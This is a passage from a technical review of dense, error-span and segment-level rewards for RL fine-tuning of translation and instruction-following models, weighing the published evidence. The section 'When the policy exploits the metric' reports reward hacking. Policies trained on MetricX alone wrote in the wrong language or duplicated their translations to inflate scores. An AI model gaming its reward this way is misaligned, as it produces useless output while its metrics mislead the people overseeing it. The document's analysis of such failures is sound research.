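On COMET22, token rewards improved on supervised training only with the custom map, which also beat sentence-level rewards by about a point. The MQM, binary and reversed custom maps differ by no more than 0.1, which is too little to rank them from one result each.

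Adding up rewards by hand is also a limited way to check a reward map. The binary map ranked the three invented translations correctly but didn't improve the policy. Ranking complete translations doesn't measure how noisy the rewards are or how easily PPO can learn from them.

The chrF score fell by 7 to 8 points with every severity map, while BLEU rose with three of them. This is strange because these two measures of overlap usually move together. The cause is probably something all five runs shared, such as a change in formatting, rather than the severity map.

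### Do gradual steps explain the result?

Ramos and colleagues attribute the custom map's lead to its gradual steps, arguing that abrupt changes in reward can destabilize learning. From correct text to critical errors, the reward falls by 4, then 2, then 1 in the custom map, compared with 1, then 4, then 20 in the MQM map.

The reversed custom map tests whether gradual steps explain the custom map's lead over the MQM map, because its steps of 1, 2 and 4 are just as gradual as the custom map's. On COMET22, it scored 1.27 points below the custom map and no better than the MQM map. It scored slightly higher than the MQM map on xCOMET and BLEU, so gradual steps may help a little, but they can't account for most of the lead.

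Something else must explain the difference between the two custom maps. One has only positive rewards and its largest step between correct text and minor errors, while the other has only negative rewards and its largest step between major and critical errors. The reversed MQM map shares both features with the positive custom map but did worst by far, so those features aren't enough either. Its rewards for correct words are about three times as large, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker and gives the value model larger totals to learn. Its reward also drops by 20 at the first minor error, so its failure is compatible with the gradual-steps explanation.

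Two more experiments would separate these possibilities. Subtracting 8 from every number in the custom map gives 0, −4, −6 and −7, which keeps the differences between the rewards but removes the reward for length. If that map still reached about 87, the sign of the rewards wouldn't matter. Multiplying the custom map by 3 would test the effect of scale. Each experiment would need several runs, since the differences are about one point.

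### How well detectors agree with people

The rewards from a severity map can only be as good as the error spans used to compute them. On news translations from 2022, the smaller xCOMET model had an average F1 of 0.27 against spans marked by human annotators, and the larger one had 0.28. GPT-4 reached 0.26 with five examples in its prompt. Without a reference translation, the smaller and larger xCOMET models scored 0.24 and 0.26.

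Obvious errors are easier to detect. Guerreiro and colleagues inserted errors such as negations, wrong numbers and wrong names into English translations that had seemed free of errors. The smaller model found no errors in 0.2% to 9.8% of the altered translations, depending on the type of error and the source language. The rewards are therefore more trustworthy for a wrong number than for an awkward phrase.

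Most newer detectors build on generative language models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 to list error spans with their severities and categories. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) uses small classifiers to pick the MQM categories relevant to a translation, then prompts a larger model with only those categories' descriptions. The results are still poor. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best detectors in the 2025 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had a character-level F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators.

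Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on two public datasets. The 2023 dataset has MQM annotations. The 2025 dataset uses a simpler scheme, in which annotators mark spans with severities but no categories and choose the overall score themselves. The table shows the F1 between human annotators and the range of F1 between the four models and human annotators.

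| What had to match | People, 2023 | Models, 2023 | People, 2025 | Models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the span | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| The same characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Missing text | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07–0.15 |

The three open-weight models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so better settings or newer models might close some of the gap. The 2023 scores may also be too high, because the models could have been trained on that data.

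Minor errors are a particular problem for the custom map because its largest step is between correct text and a minor error, the distinction that people and models make least reliably. Falsely marking a word as a minor error halves its reward. Under the MQM map, the same mistake subtracts only 1 point, but a false critical mark subtracts 25 points per word.

A detector may agree poorly with human annotations because the annotators missed errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. The larger xCOMET model and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a GPT-4 model for errors, covered 33% to 44% of the errors the translators found. These figures don't count false alarms, so a detector can raise its coverage by marking more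 text.

False alarms on good translations matter especially in training, because they penalize the policy when it has nothing to fix. On the 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3.1 had an F1 of only 0.05 for recognizing error-free texts, compared with 0.47 between human annotators. WMT (2026) has made detecting error-free texts a separate task in this year's contest, alongside span detection.

People can also revise a detector's error marks, as in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), where the marks come from GEMBA-MQM or from a Gemini model fine-tuned on earlier human marks. According to Almaghout and colleagues' summary, revision finds errors that people had missed and takes up to 12% less time than marking from scratch. Revision is still too slow for scoring every translation during PPO, but it could supply better training data for a detector.

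Anyone who uses a language model as the detector should also check that its error spans are in the right place. When Almaghout and colleagues asked models for the character positions of each error, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the text the models quoted. The researchers instead searched for the quoted text and used the first match, which can be the wrong one if the text appears more than once.

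A worse failure appeared in translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, and human annotators scored these zero, as the instructions required. The models had the same instructions but consistently gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. Training a policy on those scores would not penalize it for using Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic.

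## Effects of error-span rewards on translation quality

Error spans may improve a translation model more than a single score for the whole translation, even though both the span detector and the score are unreliable. Ramos and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using three models, several reward metrics and two rounds of human evaluation.

### The main comparison

Besides NLLB, they trained TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialized for translation, and Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters. After supervised training on human translations, they compared several ways to improve the models further. PPO used either one xCOMET score per translation or error-span rewards under the custom severity map. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) used pairs of better and worse translations, also ranked by xCOMET, without reinforcement learning.

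For comparison, one other run used a sentence score computed from the same error spans, and another used token-level rewards based on partial BLEU, the BLEU score of the unfinished translation. The table shows COMET22 scores for English-German on the WMT24 test set, which the researchers used because Tower's training data had included the WMT18 test set.

| Training | NLLB | Tower | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
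| Starting model | 64.30 | 71.80 | 54.84 |
| Supervised | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| CPO with xCOMET | 64.70 | 70.65 | 69.22 |
| PPO, BLEU per sentence | 65.50 | 72.26 | 69.96 |
| PPO, partial BLEU per token | 65.49 | 72.22 | 70.02 |
| PPO, xCOMET per sentence | 65.50 | 72.73 | 70.82 |
| PPO, sentence score from error spans | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| PPO, error-span rewards | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |

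All three models scored highest when trained with span rewards, but the lead over sentence-level xCOMET ranged from 0.3 points for Gemma to 1.9 for Tower. For NLLB on the older test sets, the lead was about 1.1 points from English into German and French, 0.7 from German into English, and only 0.2 from French into English. There, span training lowered the xCOMET score from 95.34 to 95.27, although the paper claims gains on every neural metric.

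The paper's significance tests account for variation between test sentences but not between training runs. The span method also benefited from using the severity map that had performed best out of five.

### Is density the reason?

The last two rows of the table use the same error spans, but one method averages them into a single score and the other rewards each token. Token rewards did better by 0.7 to 2.3 points, which suggests that the location of the errors matters. With BLEU, however, moving from sentence rewards to token rewards changed the score by no more than 0.06 points, so denser rewards alone are evidently not enough to improve translation.

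BLEU may be a poor guide to which words are wrong, since it penalizes a good synonym as much as a mistake. But the two comparisons also differ in reward size. Partial BLEU scores normally add up to the final score, so the total stays the same. The custom severity map gives 8 for every correct token, or 240 for a flawless translation of 30 tokens, whereas a sentence-level xCOMET score is at most 1. Unless the training code rescaled the rewards, the KL penalty constrained the span-trained policy far less. According to the paper, its reward scales aren't directly comparable and clipping also differed. A sentence-level run with a larger reward or a smaller $\beta$ would show how much of the lead comes from scale.

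The gain from span rewards also depended on the algorithm. On English-French, REINFORCE scored 86.11 on COMET22 with sentence-level xCOMET and 86.24 with span rewards, a gain of 0.13 points. With PPO, the gain was 1.14 points. In the paper's token-level REINFORCE formula, each token's update uses only that token's reward, so a word is not penalized for an error it causes later in the sentence. PPO's advantage estimates include later rewards, but they also include the custom map's reward for every additional word, so the larger gain under PPO could come from better credit assignment, fuller translations, or both.

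xCOMET is much slower than BLEU. It processed 764 tokens a second in the paper's tests, compared with 224,000 for BLEU, so scoring a million tokens would take about 22 minutes instead of 5 seconds. But a team that already trains on sentence-level xCOMET would pay almost nothing more to use the error spans, which come with the score.

### Why related metrics exaggerate gains

COMET22 is related to xCOMET, the metric used for the rewards. Training on a metric's scores favors translations that the metric overrates as well as those that are good. A second metric reveals this problem only if its errors differ from those of the first.

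Suppose a metric $m$ scores each translation as its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If selecting translations by $m$ raises the average score by 2 points, 1 point is quality and 1 is error. If a second metric's errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with those of $m$, its average score rises by 1.5 points. A third of that gain is error, even though nobody trained on the second metric.

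*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect, which it calls metric interference, in translation. In one experiment, a newer version of Tower wrote 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. A metric scored each candidate using the others as references, and the program kept the one with the best average score.

| Choice of translation | COMET22 | BLEURT | xCOMET | BLEU |
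|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, no metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 44.46 |
| Selected by COMET22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 40.21 |
| Selected by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 39.14 |
| Selected by BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 44.34 |

COMET22 and BLEURT, another neural metric, each gave its highest score to the translations selected with it. Selecting by COMET22 also raised xCOMET by 0.7 points but lowered BLEU by more than 4. Some of the gain on neural metrics may be real, because people generally prefer translations selected this way to ordinary ones. But when Pombal and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings of English-Chinese translations, COMET22 overrated the selected ones.

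The disagreement between COMET22 and chrF came from about a third of the translations, so a system's average score can hide it. Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the affected metric by predicting its score from several other metrics, using translations from models that that metric hasn't influenced.

Interference was weaker when a metric was used to select training data. Gemma models trained on data chosen with CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX each scored best on the metric used to choose their data, but on most metrics all three beat a model trained on random data. Pombal and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which also affects translations through the model's parameters but could have a larger effect than data selection because it optimizes the metric over many updates.

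### What the translators found

In the first human evaluation, two professional translators scored 200 of NLLB's English-German translations from the WMT18 test set on a scale from 0 to 100. The COMET22 column covers the whole test set.

| Training | COMET22 | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.02 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Supervised | 87.18 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| PPO, xCOMET per sentence | 87.18 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
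| PPO, error-span rewards | 88.27 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators rated sentence-level PPO above supervised training, although COMET22 showed no gain. Span training added 1.1 points on COMET22, but the translators saw no further improvement. Pombal and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that when two systems differ by more than one COMET22 point, people should prefer the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time. The human scores here show nothing close to that preference, as one would expect if much of the COMET22 gain came from errors that the two metrics share.

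The second evaluation was more favorable to span rewards. It compared Tower's translations of WMT24 texts after sentence-level and span-based PPO, using 50 texts from each of four bands of source length. Span training averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than sentence-level training. It scored higher in every band, most clearly for longer texts. Because each band had the same number of texts, the average could differ for a service that mostly translates short sentences.

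BLEU scores were consistent with the human evaluations in both cases. On the WMT18 set, NLLB scored 42.63 with span training and 43.09 with sentence-level training. On the WMT24 set, Tower scored 46.92 with span training and 45.59 with sentence-level training. Two cases are too few to show that BLEU is reliable, but they support the view that Tower's gain was real and that most of NLLB's gain was not.

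The advantage on long texts fits the credit-assignment argument for denser rewards. But the custom map also discourages omissions, and a longer text has more content to omit. A human evaluation that counted omissions separately could distinguish between these explanations.

### The fall in chrF

On English-French, chrF fell from 67.59 to 60.07. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to optimize tokens at the expense of character-level accuracy. If so, chrF should have fallen similarly on English-German, but NLLB's score stayed about the same on the WMT18 set, and Tower's rose from 63.30 to 65.63 on the WMT24 set.

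The fall appeared only on the TED talks, in both directions between English and French. It occurred with both PPO and REINFORCE, but not when the token rewards came from BLEU. Shorter translations are unlikely to explain it, because BLEU also penalizes those, and BLEU scores rose.

The reversed MQM map scored 4.2 BLEU points below the ordinary MQM map, but only 0.9 chrF points below it. A change in formatting could explain this difference, or perhaps a different chrF setting for these runs, though both are guesses. Recomputing chrF from the saved translations would test them. Until then, the English-French result is weaker evidence for span rewards than the German results.

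### Error spans in TranslateGemma

The clearest recent use of span rewards is in TranslateGemma, a family of translation models that Google built from Gemma 3. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google first trained the models on human and synthetic translations, then used reinforcement learning with five rewards:

- MetricX, a neural metric that gives one quality score without seeing a reference translation;
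- AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 that marks error spans;
- a language model that marks spans that don't sound like a native speaker's writing;
- chrF, compared with a synthetic reference translation;
- a general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

A sentence score gives every token the same advantage, and span rewards add a separate advantage for each token. A good translation with one wrong word can therefore have positive advantages everywhere except at that word. AutoMQM's rewards use the standard MQM weights, which gave Ramos and colleagues no improvement on COMET22. Combining these rewards with MetricX and chrF may make the weights more useful, since both metrics can penalize an omission that the error spans miss.

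MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs in the automatic evaluation. This is weak evidence, because MetricX was also used to select the synthetic translations and as a reward. COMET22 scores improved too, which the report presents as confirmation from a metric that had not been optimized.

In the human evaluation, professional translators marked errors in ten language directions. The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma did better than the original Gemma 3 of the same size in seven directions, about equally well in the two into German, and worse from Japanese into English. Google traced the Japanese result to mistranslated names, although other types of error had become less common. This result is disappointing because span rewards should correct local errors such as wrong names.

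The smaller model provides a stricter test of the automatic scores. The report describes the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma as better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The next table compares the two models on the seven translation directions from English that have both kinds of score; lower scores are better.

| From English into | MetricX, TranslateGemma 12B | MetricX, Gemma 3 27B | People, TranslateGemma 12B | People, Gemma 3 27B |
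|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.17 | 2.60 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Marathi | 3.47 | 4.11 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Swahili | 5.36 | 5.92 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| German | 1.36 | 1.63 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Korean | 2.97 | 3.43 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 2.07 | 2.47 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Serbian | 2.68 | 3.75 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

MetricX rates the smaller model better in every row, but the translators rated it better in only two and worse in four. They also rated it worse in the three directions that don't start from English. The automatic and human evaluations used different texts, so some disagreement is expected. But the disagreements mostly favor the model trained with MetricX, as they would if training had inflated its scores.

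These results don't isolate the effect of the error spans, because Google published no results for a model trained without them, and the gains over Gemma 3 include gains from supervised training.

The organizers of WMT's annual translation contest warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favor systems that had used metrics to choose among translations. They said a human ranking would replace it. Professional annotators marked error spans for the human ranking, according to Kocmi's *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025).

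### When the policy exploits the metric

Reinforcement learning can exploit a metric's weaknesses far more severely than the German results suggest. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, without any reference translations. With MetricX as the only reward, the policy learned to write in the wrong language. In an earlier trial, a very small Qwen model learned to write each translation twice, which led MetricX to treat the second copy as a reference and give the first a high score.

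Liu and colleagues added a language check, which gives the lowest possible reward to a translation in the wrong language. They also added a word-alignment score, which matches words in the source and translation by meaning. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$, and $a$ pairs match, the score combines precision $a/n$ with recall $a/m$. Invented content lowers precision, and omitted content lowers recall.

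The table shows the effect of each addition. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages, and any translation in the wrong language gets an xCOMET score of zero. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67 | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43 | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96 | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
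| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44 | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The model in the third row scores 5 points higher than the starting model on xCOMET but more than 3 points lower on spBLEU. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in spBLEU to added content in the translations, though the starting model's translations were even longer. Adding word alignment raised spBLEU by almost 6 points and slightly lowered xCOMET. A developer relying on xCOMET would therefore have chosen the version without word alignment, even though xCOMET comes from a different research group than MetricX.

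People preferred the final model's translations to the starting model's in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani into Portuguese (with 34% ties) and 51% from English into Kannada (with 39% ties). These gains came entirely from rewards for complete translations, so a better sentence-level reward can also improve translation quality a lot.

Error spans from xCOMET wouldn't necessarily prevent these failures. In one of the paper's examples, xCOMET scored a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100 when the task was to translate into Chinese. It would be sensible to add a language check to span rewards.

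### Do error spans still beat sentence scores?

No published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison of span rewards with sentence scores using a current model and human evaluation. TranslateGemma combines the two types of reward, and other recent projects have mostly tried to improve rewards in different ways. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO training in which a language model scores each translation on several criteria, including accuracy and cultural appropriateness. *GRRM* (2026) argues that a judge often misses small differences when it scores translations one at a time, and compares the translations in a group instead.

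*PAMT* (2026) derives dense rewards from a frozen model's predictions rather than from error spans. It rewards each step of a response according to how much that step helps the frozen model predict the reference translation, then divides the reward evenly among the step's tokens. *PEGRL* (2026) adds post-editing, the correction of a draft translation, to GRPO. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's xCOMET score on English-Finnish by 23.5 points, compared with 15.5 for an earlier GRPO method. Gains that large probably include real improvement, but xCOMET can't show how much.

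The reward in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) is the average of BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. This average is a crude measure of quality, but using it as the reward makes xCOMET a more independent test. In the paper's experiments, GRPO had trouble improving a model after supervised training because the model's outputs had become too uniform. Span rewards could help because they can still differ between good and bad words when every translation in a group gets the same sentence score.

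The effect of error-span rewards depends on the quality of the spans, which is still poor. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested two language-model evaluators against unusually thorough human annotations. GEMBA-MQM found 20% of the errors, and 42% of its marks were correct. MQM-AE found 22%, and 54% of its marks were correct. Both did better on serious errors, finding about 40% of them. The same evaluators' sentence scores were also poor, identifying the better of two translations only 61% and 63% of the time.

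As translation models improve, false alarms will probably make up a larger share of the marked spans, because there will be fewer real errors to find. Error-span rewards are more promising for long documents, where human evaluators saw the clearest benefit. Google could test this by retraining TranslateGemma without the token-level advantages and having translators compare the two versions on long texts.

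## Testing whether segment rewards improved the model

A policy trained with segment rewards will usually beat its starting model, but so will a policy trained with ordinary RLHF. To find out whether the segments helped, one has to train a second policy that differs only in its rewards. A fair comparison needs:

- a whole-response baseline with the same preference data, prompts and number of updates;
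- a separate search for good settings for each method, over the same range of values, because the best $\beta$ and $\lambda$ depend on when rewards arrive;
- a comparison at matched length, since judges tend to prefer longer answers and segment rewards can make answers longer;
- several training runs per method, with different random seeds;
- a judge that had no part in producing the reward.

Researchers often skip the repeated runs because of their cost, but a single run can be misleading. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a study of agents that act over several turns, the best kind of reward gave every turn equal credit. Its five runs scored between 0.504 and 0.608, and their average was 0.053 higher than that of five runs with credit aimed at particular turns. But two of the runs with targeted credit scored 0.539 and 0.553, so a comparison of one run each could have favored either kind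 of reward.

Two further controls test whether the position of the rewards matters. One adds up the dense rewards and gives the total at the end of the response. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) includes a baseline of this kind, and training this baseline with PPO instead of REINFORCE made no significant difference, so a value model apparently didn't help much there. The other control shuffles the rewards among the parts of a response. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, shuffled credit averaged 0.513 and targeted credit 0.499 on the same four seeds, so targeting gave the agents no advantage. The same control would be easy to apply to text segments.

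### The detoxification experiment

The detoxification experiment of Wu and colleagues came close to changing only the density of the reward. Let $q_j$ be the score from their toxicity detector, Perspective, after sentence $j$, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and $q_0$ the score before the first sentence. Sentence $j$ earns $q_{j-1} - q_j$, and in a continuation of $J$ sentences the intermediate scores cancel:

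$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} (q_{j-1} - q_j) = q_0 - q_J = (1 - q_J) - (1 - q_0)$$

The whole-response reward is $1 - q_J$, which exceeds the sum of the sentence rewards by $1 - q_0$, an amount that doesn't depend on what the policy writes. Suppose the score starts at 0.05 and is 0.10, 0.60 and 0.55 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.05, which add up to −0.50, and the whole-response reward is 0.45. Only the sentence rewards show that the second sentence caused the problem.

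The table gives averages over three runs. Wu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text. GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer a model while it generates text.

| Method | Highest toxicity of four samples | Perplexity | Share of distinct three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, starting model | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.931 |
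| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.922 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.926 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.932 |

Sentence rewards lowered toxicity by 0.111 from the starting model, compared with 0.062 for the whole-response reward. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, and the text remained almost as fluent as before training.

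Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both methods but chose $\beta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ for the whole-response run and $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the sentence run. They had found that a stronger KL penalty lowers perplexity but leaves the text more toxic, so the sentence run's weaker penalty could explain some of its drop in toxicity. But the weaker penalty should also have raised perplexity, and the sentence policy had lower perplexity than the whole-response policy. A curve of toxicity against perplexity at several values of $\beta$ would show the size of the advantage better than one point per method.

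The choice of checkpoint may have widened the gap in fluency. For each method, Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest toxicity on the validation set, regardless of perplexity. If the model trained with whole-response rewards kept getting less toxic and less fluent, this rule would have picked a late, less fluent checkpoint.

A more serious weakness is that Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score. The policy that learned faster may have exploited Perspective's mistakes more, even though both policies had the same opportunity. Scoring the outputs with a second toxicity detector, or having people read a few hundred samples, could check this. The perplexity results are only partly reassuring, because GPT-2 XL will tend to assign low perplexity to text similar to what GPT-2 large already writes.

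Continuations were limited to 48 tokens, or two to three sentences, so most could have received only one or two more rewards than under the whole-response method, yet the difference was large. Toxicity may be an unusually favorable case, since one sentence is often responsible for the whole score.

### Four densities on general instructions

Yin and colleagues ran the main comparison for general text. They trained a separate reward model for each density and used it in PPO. Phi3-mini had already received preference training, while the other two models had received only supervised training.

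| Model and reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | Length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi3-mini**, starting model | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 490 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 623 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 671 | 7.51 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 533 | 7.58 |
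| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |
| **Phi3.1-mini**, starting model | 14.93 | 10.19 | 1,271 | 14.5 | 476 | 7.00 |
| Whole response | 19.39 | 14.78 | 1,542 | 19.5 | 524 | 7.26 |
| Token | 22.48 | 19.25 | 1,687 | 23.2 | 525 | 7.43 |
| Segment | 26.19 | 23.85 | 1,795 | 28.5 | 585 | 7.49 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, starting model | 16.31 | 9.50 | 1,221 | 10.4 | 469 | 6.82 |
| Whole response | 21.20 | 20.99 | 2,218 | 18.7 | 513 | 7.11 |
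| Token | 23.84 | 20.87 | 1,744 | 26.0 | 622 | 7.13 |
| Segment | 25.11 | 28.57 | 2,264 | 30.4 | 616 | 7.15 |

Training with segment rewards gives the highest score on every quality measure for all three models. On the length-controlled measure, it scores 3.9 to 6.8 points higher than training with whole-response rewards and 1.3 to 3.7 points higher than training with token rewards. The MT-Bench scores add little evidence, because the three trained Llama policies differ by no more than 0.04.

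Correcting for answer length changes the results. The sentence baseline's answers are 21% longer than the whole-response policy's. It leads that policy by almost 4 points on AlpacaEval before the correction but trails it by 1.5 points afterward. Similarly, on Llama-3-8B, the segment policy's lead over the token policy shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.3.

Length can't explain all of the segment method's results, though. On Phi3-mini, the segment policy's Arena-Hard answers were 5% shorter than the whole-response policy's, yet its win rate was 2.7 points higher. On Llama-3-8B, its answers were about as long as the token policy's, and its win rate was 4.4 points higher. Its 11.7-point lead over the whole-response policy on Llama-3-8B is harder to interpret because its answers were 20% longer and these win rates aren't corrected for length.

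Yin and colleagues conclude that sentence and token rewards don't generally improve on whole-response rewards, but their results support this only for Phi3-mini. On the other two models, they didn't test sentence rewards, and token rewards beat whole-response rewards in every length-controlled and Arena-Hard comparison. On Llama-3-8B, segment rewards beat the whole-response baseline by 3.9 points and token rewards beat it by 2.6. Most of the gain from segment rewards could therefore come from having dense rewards of any kind, and less of it from the choice of segments.

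### How certain the ranking is

The paper reports one score per policy, without repeated training runs or confidence intervals. With 805 prompts and win rates near 25%, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 2 points, or somewhat less because both policies answer the same prompts. The 6.8-point gain on Phi3.1-mini is therefore clear, the gains of about 4 points on the other models are suggestive, and the 1.3-point lead over token rewards on Llama-3-8B could easily be chance.

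This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of one method varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores of two equally good methods would differ by 3 points or more over a quarter of the time. The methods ranked in the same order on all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but two of those models are closely related.

The segment method may also have been tuned more than the baselines. Yin and colleagues published results for nine versions of it on Phi3-mini, with different cutoffs, normalizers and placements, and scored them on the same benchmarks as the main comparison. They say they tuned the baselines enough for a fair comparison but don't list what they tried. This objection applies less to the results for Phi3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B, since all the published ablations used Phi3-mini.

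According to the paper, GPT-4o judged all three benchmarks, although the AlpacaEval configuration it names is for GPT-4 Turbo. Neither model scored responses during PPO. But the reward models were trained on a mixture of public preference datasets, and in a replication it would be worth checking how many of those labels came from a GPT-4 model. Such labels may have trained the reward models to favor the same kinds of responses as the judge. That would raise the scores of all the trained policies, possibly most for the policy that optimized its reward best.

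### Benchmarks without a judge

Yin and colleagues also ran the Phi3-mini policies on the six OpenLLM Leaderboard tests, which have known answers and so need no judge. The average score barely changed, and they conclude that their method avoids the "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities during preference training. But the change on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, differed from the change on the other five tests.

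| Reward | All six tests (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average of the other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.79 | 81.6 | 68.6 |
| Whole response | 70.29 | 77.8 | 68.8 |
| Sentence | 70.70 | 84.1 | 68.0 |
| Segment | 70.98 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
| Token | 70.90 | 87.3 | 67.6 |

As rewards become denser, the arithmetic score rises and the average of the other tests falls. The segment policy scored 5.1 points higher than the starting model on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, while the whole-response policy scored 3.8 lower. But the segment policy lost about 2 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 2.5 on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. These small losses may be noise in a single run. The stable overall average depends on the large arithmetic gain, so it is weak evidence that the model's other abilities didn't get worse.

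The arithmetic result is worth replicating because a judge's preference for long or polished answers can't affect it, and because the 9-point gap between segment and whole-response rewards is the largest between those two methods on Phi3-mini. Yin and colleagues left training on mathematics to future work, so this improvement came from training on ordinary instructions.

### Tests by other groups

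Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the comparison between entropy-based segment rewards and whole-response rewards. The closest test is in Qiu and colleagues' *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, where sentence rewards did barely better than whole-response rewards after the length correction.

Against a token-level baseline, correcting for length had the opposite effect. The sentence policy won 53.4% of raw comparisons and 62.8% of length-controlled ones, so the token policy apparently wrote longer answers. Among the reward densities that Yin and colleagues compared, however, token rewards produced the shortest AlpacaEval answers on Phi3-mini and Llama-3-8B, possibly because Yin and colleagues averaged the token rewards, while the token baseline of Qiu and colleagues learned from their sum. The effect of dense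 rewards on length depends on details of the method, so correcting for length can reverse the result of one experiment even if it barely changes another.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the sentence model without reinforcement learning. They used it to choose the best of 32 complete answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the chosen answers had a win rate more than 5 points higher than those chosen with the whole-response reward model. Each answer gets a single score in this test, so reward density does not affect the result. Sentence-level training may therefore make a reward model better at scoring complete answers, which is a separate benefit from giving the policy more frequent rewards.

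The training curves are more relevant to the effect of reward density. With the same reward model, the policy reached a higher score within one epoch when it received rewards after each sentence than when it received their total at the end. This agrees with the faster learning in the detoxification experiment, though the score on the curves is the same reward the policy was trained to maximize.

The largest test of sentence rewards on general text is in *S2T-RLHF*, where Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method divides a fixed whole-response score among the response's sentences, so all variants use the same reward model. This makes it a cleaner test of where the reward goes than training a new reward model for each reward density. Each variant also had the same optimization budget, although estimating each sentence's share takes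 extra computation.

The table shows how often each judge preferred the full method to an alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Full method against | GPT-4o-mini: wins (%) | GPT-4o-mini: losses (%) | RM-Gemma-7B: wins (%) | RM-Gemma-7B: losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response reward | 53.0 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 39.5 |
| Sentence rewards only | 54.5 | 35.4 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| Token rewards only | 48.6 | 41.6 | 52.2 | 43.5 |

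Both judges rate the combination of sentence and token rewards above ordinary RLHF, but their results differ on whether sentence rewards alone help. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the combination's margin over sentence rewards alone is slightly larger than its margin over ordinary RLHF, which suggests that sentence rewards alone brought no improvement. RM-Gemma-7B's margins suggest that sentence rewards alone did help. Comparing sentence rewards alone directly with ordinary RLHF would be more informative.

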